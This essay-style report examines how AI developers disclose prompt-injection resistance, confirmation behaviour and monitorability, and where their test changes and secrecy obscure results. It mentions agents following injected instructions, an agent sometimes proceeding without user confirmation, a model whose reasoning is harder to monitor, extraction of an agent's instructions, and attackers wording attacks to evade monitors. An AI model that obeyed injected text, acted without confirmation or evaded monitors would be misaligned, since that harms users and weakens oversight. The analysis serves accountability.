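Gemini 4 Argon came with far more documentation. Its model card has 14 pages and its safety report 217, according to the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing and an assessment of cheating and overreach. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests, and that Google trained it to stop and ask for human confirmation.

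The 0.7% needs checking against the safety report before anyone compares it with another model's rate. The article doesn't say whether a "case" is an attempt or a scenario, whether the attacker could adapt, or whether safeguards were on. Google's summary, as quoted by thezvi, says Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios". Both statements could be true if the 0.7% counts attempts and the summary counts scenarios. Thezvi considers Argon's resistance world class but often couldn't tell what Google's scores meant. The report also compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some places and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, which thezvi says ensures that Argon always wins.

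### Tests that change or disappear

Developers have to change their tests as models improve, but each change makes it harder to see whether training has worked over time.

OpenAI's published scores don't show whether it fixed a weakness in how o3 Operator handled personal data. In May 2025, that agent avoided unsafe output on 92% of prompts in one category of personal data. Two months later, OpenAI used redefined categories for ChatGPT agent, which scored 99.6% on "semi-restrictive" data and 98.8% on "restricted" data. On a harder test, OpenAI combined all the privacy categories into a single score of 93.2%. Changing the tests was reasonable, since OpenAI had written or refined several policies for the new agent, including one on researching people online.

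OpenAI also had good reasons to replace its confirmation test in March 2026. The model now had to follow policies supplied as text, and the old test had wrongly scored many cases as failures. But OpenAI didn't report how Operator or ChatGPT agent scored on the new test, and those results would have linked the old scores to the new ones.

The Astra card drops two prompt injection tests, one on connectors and one on search and function calls. OpenAI says recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to perfect to show progress. In an earlier card, both tests drew on training data, which is another reason to prefer new attacks. But the published scores for function calls had been falling, to 97.8% for GPT-5.4. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. If that figure matches OpenAI's card and the test stayed the same, Sol failed about one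 attack in eleven shortly before OpenAI retired the test. Publishing Astra's result would have shown whether it scored close to 100%.

OpenAI gave fuller reasons for dropping two tests on which GPT-5.4 had done badly. The tests measured how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. OpenAI's staff read samples and found that the monitor and the grader were often checking for different things, so flaws in the tests could have caused much of the decline. OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of future cards until it had improved them. That is a sound reason, but OpenAI later found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and readers no longer had two of the measures that might have helped them track the change.

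A developer can prevent most of this loss by running both the old and new tests on at least one model. OpenAI did part of this in September 2026. After updating some of Astra's alignment tests, it added the model's scores on the new versions to an appendix. The card's dated change log also helps. It records that OpenAI corrected values for a health test and, to reduce confusion, removed a chart on how often models reason about being graded.

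### Whether secrecy protects users

In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI doesn't list the attacks that outside red-teamers used or the fixes that followed, "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers." It also describes only some of its defences against prompt injection. The concern about helping attackers is reasonable, since those who know what a monitor flags can word their attacks to avoid detection. Published attacks can also end up in training data, which inflates later scores. Google's reasons seem partly commercial, since thezvi attributes the vague account of Argon's safeguards to trade secrets.

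These arguments apply to only part of the checklist, mainly the attack texts, how the monitors work and some of the training data. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the number of test cases, a confidence interval, the grader's error rate or the model's score before training. Publishing the written policy carries more risk, because someone who knows when an agent stops to ask the user can try to steal data before that point. But Rehberger captured Operator's instructions within three days of its launch, so keeping them secret would have given users little protection.

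Outsiders can run public benchmarks themselves and dispute a developer's results, which they can't do with secret tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for example, reports a 33% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, and a 30% violation rate on AgentHarm, a public test of harmful agent tasks. However, developers can also train against public attacks.

Developers can instead give outside testers confidential access and let them publish the rates without the attacks. The UK AI Security Institute published useful rates from its simulations with Astra without releasing a working attack. Confidential testing with published rates seems the best compromise for prompt injection, because outside testers' findings conflicted with the near-zero rates that developers reported for Operator's monitor and Opus 4.5.

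Voluntary disclosure also penalises the most open developer. Opus 4.8's 31.5% was among the highest injection rates published in spring 2026, but VentureBeat found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had published no comparable figures. A buyer who avoided the highest published rate would favour companies that hadn't reported any.

### The AI Agent Index and disclosure rules

The 2025 AI Agent Index entry *ChatGPT Agent* shows that outsiders could repeat little of OpenAI's testing. It reports that OpenAI used internal datasets to test for prompt injection and compliance with its usage policy, and did not disclose its cybersecurity datasets. The entry names public tests for jailbreaks, factual errors and bias, but none of them measures whether an agent asks before paying or obeys a planted instruction.

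The entry lists only one third-party tester, SecureBio, which examined biological risks. OpenAI says in its card that several cybersecurity organisations also tested for prompt injection, but the card doesn't name them or give their results. According to the entry, the agent can sometimes proceed when a user doesn't answer its request for feedback. The agent's confirmation recall doesn't show how often that happens.

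The Index lists GPT-5.1 and several other models as available, but OpenAI's card describes a model from the o3 family. If the agent itself had moved to a newer model, the scores from July 2025 no longer applied to the version people were using.

For most of this period, disclosure depended on developers' promises. Google had made commitments to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, and critics told Fortune that releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card broke them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The law doesn't specifically require them to report confirmation recall or the attack success rate for prompt injection.
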